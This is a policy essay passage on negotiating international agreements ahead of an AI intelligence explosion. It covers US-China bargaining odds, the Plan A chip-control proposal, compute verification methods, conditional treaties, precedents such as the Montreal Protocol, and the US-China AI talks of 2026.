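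## Can agreements be negotiated before they are needed?

Even friendly countries took months to get the right regulators into the group planning for Credit Suisse's failure. Rivals would find it much harder to agree on how to handle an intelligence explosion, particularly after one had pulled ahead. That is a reason to negotiate early, while any country might still be the one that falls behind.

### The bargain before anyone has won

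*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that the United States and China could promise in advance that whoever develops superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling all of them, but once one of them has won, it no longer has that reason to share.

A simple model shows how the bargain changes as the odds do. Suppose the winner of a race between two countries will control 99% of the world's resources and the loser 1%. Each country dislikes risk, in the sense that every doubling of its share is worth the same to it, so going from 1% to 2% matters as much as going from 40% to 80%. If its chance of winning is p, the race is worth as much to it as a guaranteed share of:

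s = 0.99^p × 0.01^(1−p)

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the rival would accept | Leader's share in deals that suit both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% to 90% |
| 80% | 39% | 2.5% | 39% to 97.5% |
| 90% | 63% | 1.6% | 63% to 98.4% |
| 100% | 99% | 1% | 99% only |

If each country has an even chance of winning, racing is worth no more to either than a guaranteed 10% share, so both would much prefer a guaranteed half. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that US guidelines for cost-benefit analysis assume people are even more averse to risk, and with the guidelines' figure, racing is worth only about as much as a guaranteed 4%.

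A country that expects to win can still gain from a deal, but it will want better terms. If its chance of winning is above about 85%, it does better by racing than by accepting an even split, so any deal has to preserve its lead. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a deal in which rivals let the leader stay ahead in return for a credible promise to share the benefits.

The two countries may also disagree about the odds. If each thinks it has a 90% chance, each will demand at least 63%, and no division can satisfy both. Sharing honest information about their progress could therefore make a deal possible, though each side has a reason to exaggerate its progress.

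The model leaves out the danger of racing. If racing carried a 10% chance of a disaster that left both countries with nothing, even a country indifferent to risk would prefer a guaranteed half share to an even chance of winning. But leaders may care more about being ahead of their rival than about their country's share. Leaders who value only supremacy would see a half share as worth little more than a 1% share, so they would have little reason to agree early.

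### Why the winner might not keep its word

No court could force a country with superintelligent AI to hand over half of what it had gained. Its rival would know this beforehand, so it would give up little in return for a promise to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such commitments credible is very hard, but they hope AI can help. For example, if a country could verify how its rival's AI systems would behave in almost any situation, it would know better how much of a threat those systems posed.

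Another approach is to stop either side from winning outright. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, describes a scenario called Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an unofficial account by a contributor, the deal has to work even if each side cheats as much as it can. The two countries would:

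1. take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make;
2. find the existing chips, using sales records and the sheer size of large data centres;
3. put nearly all of them in data centres that both countries can inspect.

They would then raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate, and pause in the mid-2030s, when AI systems would be about as capable as the most brilliant people. Other countries would follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth.

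If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the computing power the other had added under it. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes two ways. One is a kill switch that the rival controls. The other is to build new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war. This is a serious attempt to solve the enforcement problem, but each government would have to put its most valuable industry within its rival's reach.

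Reaching such a deal may be harder than enforcing it. *Introducing Plan A* argues that China would welcome an enforced tie because it is currently behind. Friedman replies in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the concessions that would attract China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones the United States is most likely to reject. China would see a deal that kept a decisive American lead as containment. In the model's terms, the odds are no longer even, and the two governments may disagree about what they are.

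*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that the plan explains how the countries would watch and deter each other, but not how they would make joint decisions. This matters most for the ceiling. With only two parties, a majority vote is impossible, so the default decides any disagreement. The side that wants to go slower always wins if the ceiling stays put until both agree to raise it, while the side that wants to go faster wins if the ceiling rises on a schedule until both agree to stop.

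Plan A also has to be completed before it collapses. *Introducing Plan A* cites the nuclear arms treaty New START, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran, which the United States left after less than three years.

### What verification would need

A limit on AI development is only useful if each side can check where the other keeps its chips, what it uses them for, and whether it has hidden any.

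Inspectors could start visiting data centres to count chips almost at once. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a low-technology method in which they do this and install cameras to make sure no chips leave. In a more advanced method, a trusted computer nearby checks a chip's location by sending it a coded message that only that chip can answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within four milliseconds proves the chip is less than 600 kilometres away.

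Checking what the chips are doing is harder. For a training run, the developer could save regular snapshots of the model, and inspectors could rerun randomly chosen stretches of the training to see whether each snapshot leads to the next. If the developer had falsified 5% of the stretches, rerunning 60 of them would give about a 95% chance of catching at least one. The inspectors would need secure computers to do this without learning the developer's secrets. The method also covers only training, but an intelligence explosion would depend heavily on AI agents doing research, which can look much like ordinary work for customers.

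Hidden chips limit how long a deal can last. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country secretly using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. That estimate seems to depend on the deal also slowing software research. If better software kept halving the computing power needed for the same work every four and a half months, the trend Chan and colleagues use, the hidden chips could do within about 27 months what the whole stock can do today.

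*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) finds workable ways to verify some kinds of agreement but expects severe political obstacles to inspecting mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons. It recommends investing now to make later verification cheaper and less of a threat to security. Verification looks like one of the clearest cases for early work. *Introducing Plan A* says the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready, and diplomats can't shorten that by negotiating faster.

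### Smaller agreements to prepare now

Most proposals are much less ambitious than joint control of the world's chips. Chan and colleagues want governments to share information about incidents, develop norms for reporting early signs of an intelligence explosion, and fund research on verification. They also suggest that countries decide whether and how they would deter a rival from scaling up automated AI research, and make their position clear. If a country announces its limits only after a rival has exceeded them, it could cause the conflict it wanted to prevent.

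Chatham House (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, recommends "off-the-shelf" treaties that governments draft in calm conditions and adopt when a crisis creates the will to do so. It sets three requirements:

- the countries have already settled the scope, the main obligations and the general approach to compliance;
- the text has separate parts, so that governments can choose those that fit the crisis;
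- existing bodies are ready to monitor and enforce it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research while leaving current applications available.

A conditional treaty goes further, because countries ratify it in advance and its obligations start when the world crosses an agreed threshold. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest one for property in space, whose rules would apply only once an intelligence explosion has begun or the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. As with companies' if-then commitments, sceptics can sign without expecting to give up much, because they think the threshold will never be crossed.

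The threshold in a conditional AI treaty may be crossed just as one country realises it is winning, and that country might then withdraw. Many treaties let a member leave at short notice. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, from which North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, requires three months' notice. In an intelligence explosion, a country could pull far ahead in that time, so a conditional AI treaty would need a longer notice period and inspections that continued throughout it.

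### What earlier treaties suggest

Some agreements can wait until after a disaster. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, the Soviet Union didn't announce the accident until two days later, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted a convention requiring countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. It took effect a month later.

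They could move quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on reporting such accidents the year before. The convention was also undemanding, since countries could report accidents without changing how they ran their reactors. Governments didn't adopt a convention on reactor safety until 1994. They might similarly agree on AI incident reports within months of a disaster, but limits on AI research would probably take far longer, and in an intelligence explosion even five months could be too long.

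The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, shows how to write limits that can change. Its members can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers without negotiating a new treaty. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The change binds every member after about six months, without parliaments having to ratify it. The original text required rich countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the century. By 1992, members had agreed to end nearly all of that use by 1996.

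An AI treaty could use the same procedure to lower a limit on computing power as software improves. But if software kept improving at the recent rate, the computing power needed for a given ability would fall by about 60% in the six months before each change took effect. A schedule of automatic reductions, which members could vote to suspend, would work better.

Adding a new group of chemicals to the protocol is slower, because countries must ratify an amendment. Chatham House cites the 2016 Kigali Amendment, on refrigerant gases called HFCs, as a success for off-the-shelf drafting, since an American-led text was ready years before countries agreed. But the draft saved time only once there was enough political support, which took seven years to build after the United States, Canada and Mexico first proposed an amendment in 2009.

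The World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement is less encouraging. After more than three years of talks, countries adopted it in May 2025 but left the hardest question to an annex. Poorer countries want a guaranteed share of vaccines in return for supplying samples of dangerous viruses, while countries with large drug companies are wary of binding those companies. The agreement can't open for signature until members adopt the annex, and they were still negotiating it in May 2026. Chatham House says the agreement's terms on funding and fair access to vaccines are weak or missing.

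The countries that negotiated before the next pandemic already knew which of them had vaccine factories. Negotiating early is therefore not enough to put countries behind a veil of ignorance. Most governments also know that they won't build the leading AI models, so a global deal on sharing the benefits could stall for the same reason. The argument for negotiating early works best for agreements between the few countries that might still build those models.

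Chatham House doubts that countries will agree on much before a crisis, and finds that not every crisis leads them to agree. The 2008 financial crisis produced lasting rules because it hurt all the major economies at once, experts understood the cause, and central banks and finance ministries already had the authority to act. COVID-19 produced much less, partly because governments argued over where it came from and who was to blame. An AI failure that froze payments worldwide might lead governments to cooperate, but an escaped model that Washington and Beijing blamed on each other could make cooperation harder. If so, governments would do well to agree first on a shared method for tracing AI incidents to their source.

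### Contracts signed in advance

Agreements between governments and companies can be quicker to arrange, but they tend to favour whoever signs first. Before the 2009 influenza pandemic, several rich countries had signed vaccine contracts that took effect when WHO declared a pandemic, and they claimed most of the early supply. By mid-November 2020, rich countries with 14% of the world's people had likewise claimed 51% of the roughly 7.5 billion COVID-19 vaccine doses reserved by governments.

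Poorer countries can also use contracts if they arrange them early enough. Under a 2011 agreement on pandemic influenza, WHO signed contracts with manufacturers for about 10% of their future pandemic vaccine production. These contracts give countries without factories a claim on vaccine that doesn't depend on donations, though they are untested because there hasn't been an influenza pandemic since.

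For AI, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments support safety research and useful applications by allocating computing power and making advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if somebody develops it. A government could also pay a cloud company for the right to use 10,000 chips at a day's notice for $2 an hour each. A month's use would cost about $15 million. Without the contract, the chips might cost several times as much during an intelligence explosion, or be unavailable because developers wanted them for their own research. Similar contracts could secure engineers to help in an emergency, or access to a company's records after an incident.

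A contract with a supplier doesn't stop the supplier's government from blocking delivery. In 2021 India restricted vaccine exports during a severe wave of COVID-19, which cut off the main supplier to COVAX, the international programme for poorer countries. Foreign users of Anthropic's models lost access in the same way in June 2026. Countries that rely on American computing power would therefore need either a promise from the US government as well as a contract with the company, or some of the chips in their own territory.

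### Where the talks stand

The most important recent agreement is between the United States and China. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Before the leaders met again in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he described the dialogue as a way to prevent misunderstandings.

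Neither government has committed to limits on AI development. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The model predicts this behavior from a country confident of winning. Chatham House likewise argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry while it hosts so many of the largest companies.

After the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This is broader than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean approving each strike or just switching on a system, and neither country could easily check what the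 other's weapons do.

The incident channel is the most practical part, and it resembles what the players in RAND's war game wanted. Its value depends on details such as who would staff it and what would happen after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on November 17 that the governments hadn't specified either in their official statements.

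A hotline between technical staff may be more reliable than one between senior politicians, who can refuse a call to make a point. The United States and China have had a direct line between their defence ministries since 2008, but when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart. Since 1988, American and Russian centres with staff on duty around the clock have exchanged standard messages about matters such as missile launches. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would still give notice of launches.

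An AI channel could copy this arrangement, with a fixed form on which the sender states which model is involved, whether it is still running, where it might have spread and what help is needed. The governments would have to decide in advance which incidents require a message, and could send each other test alerts to check that somebody answers.
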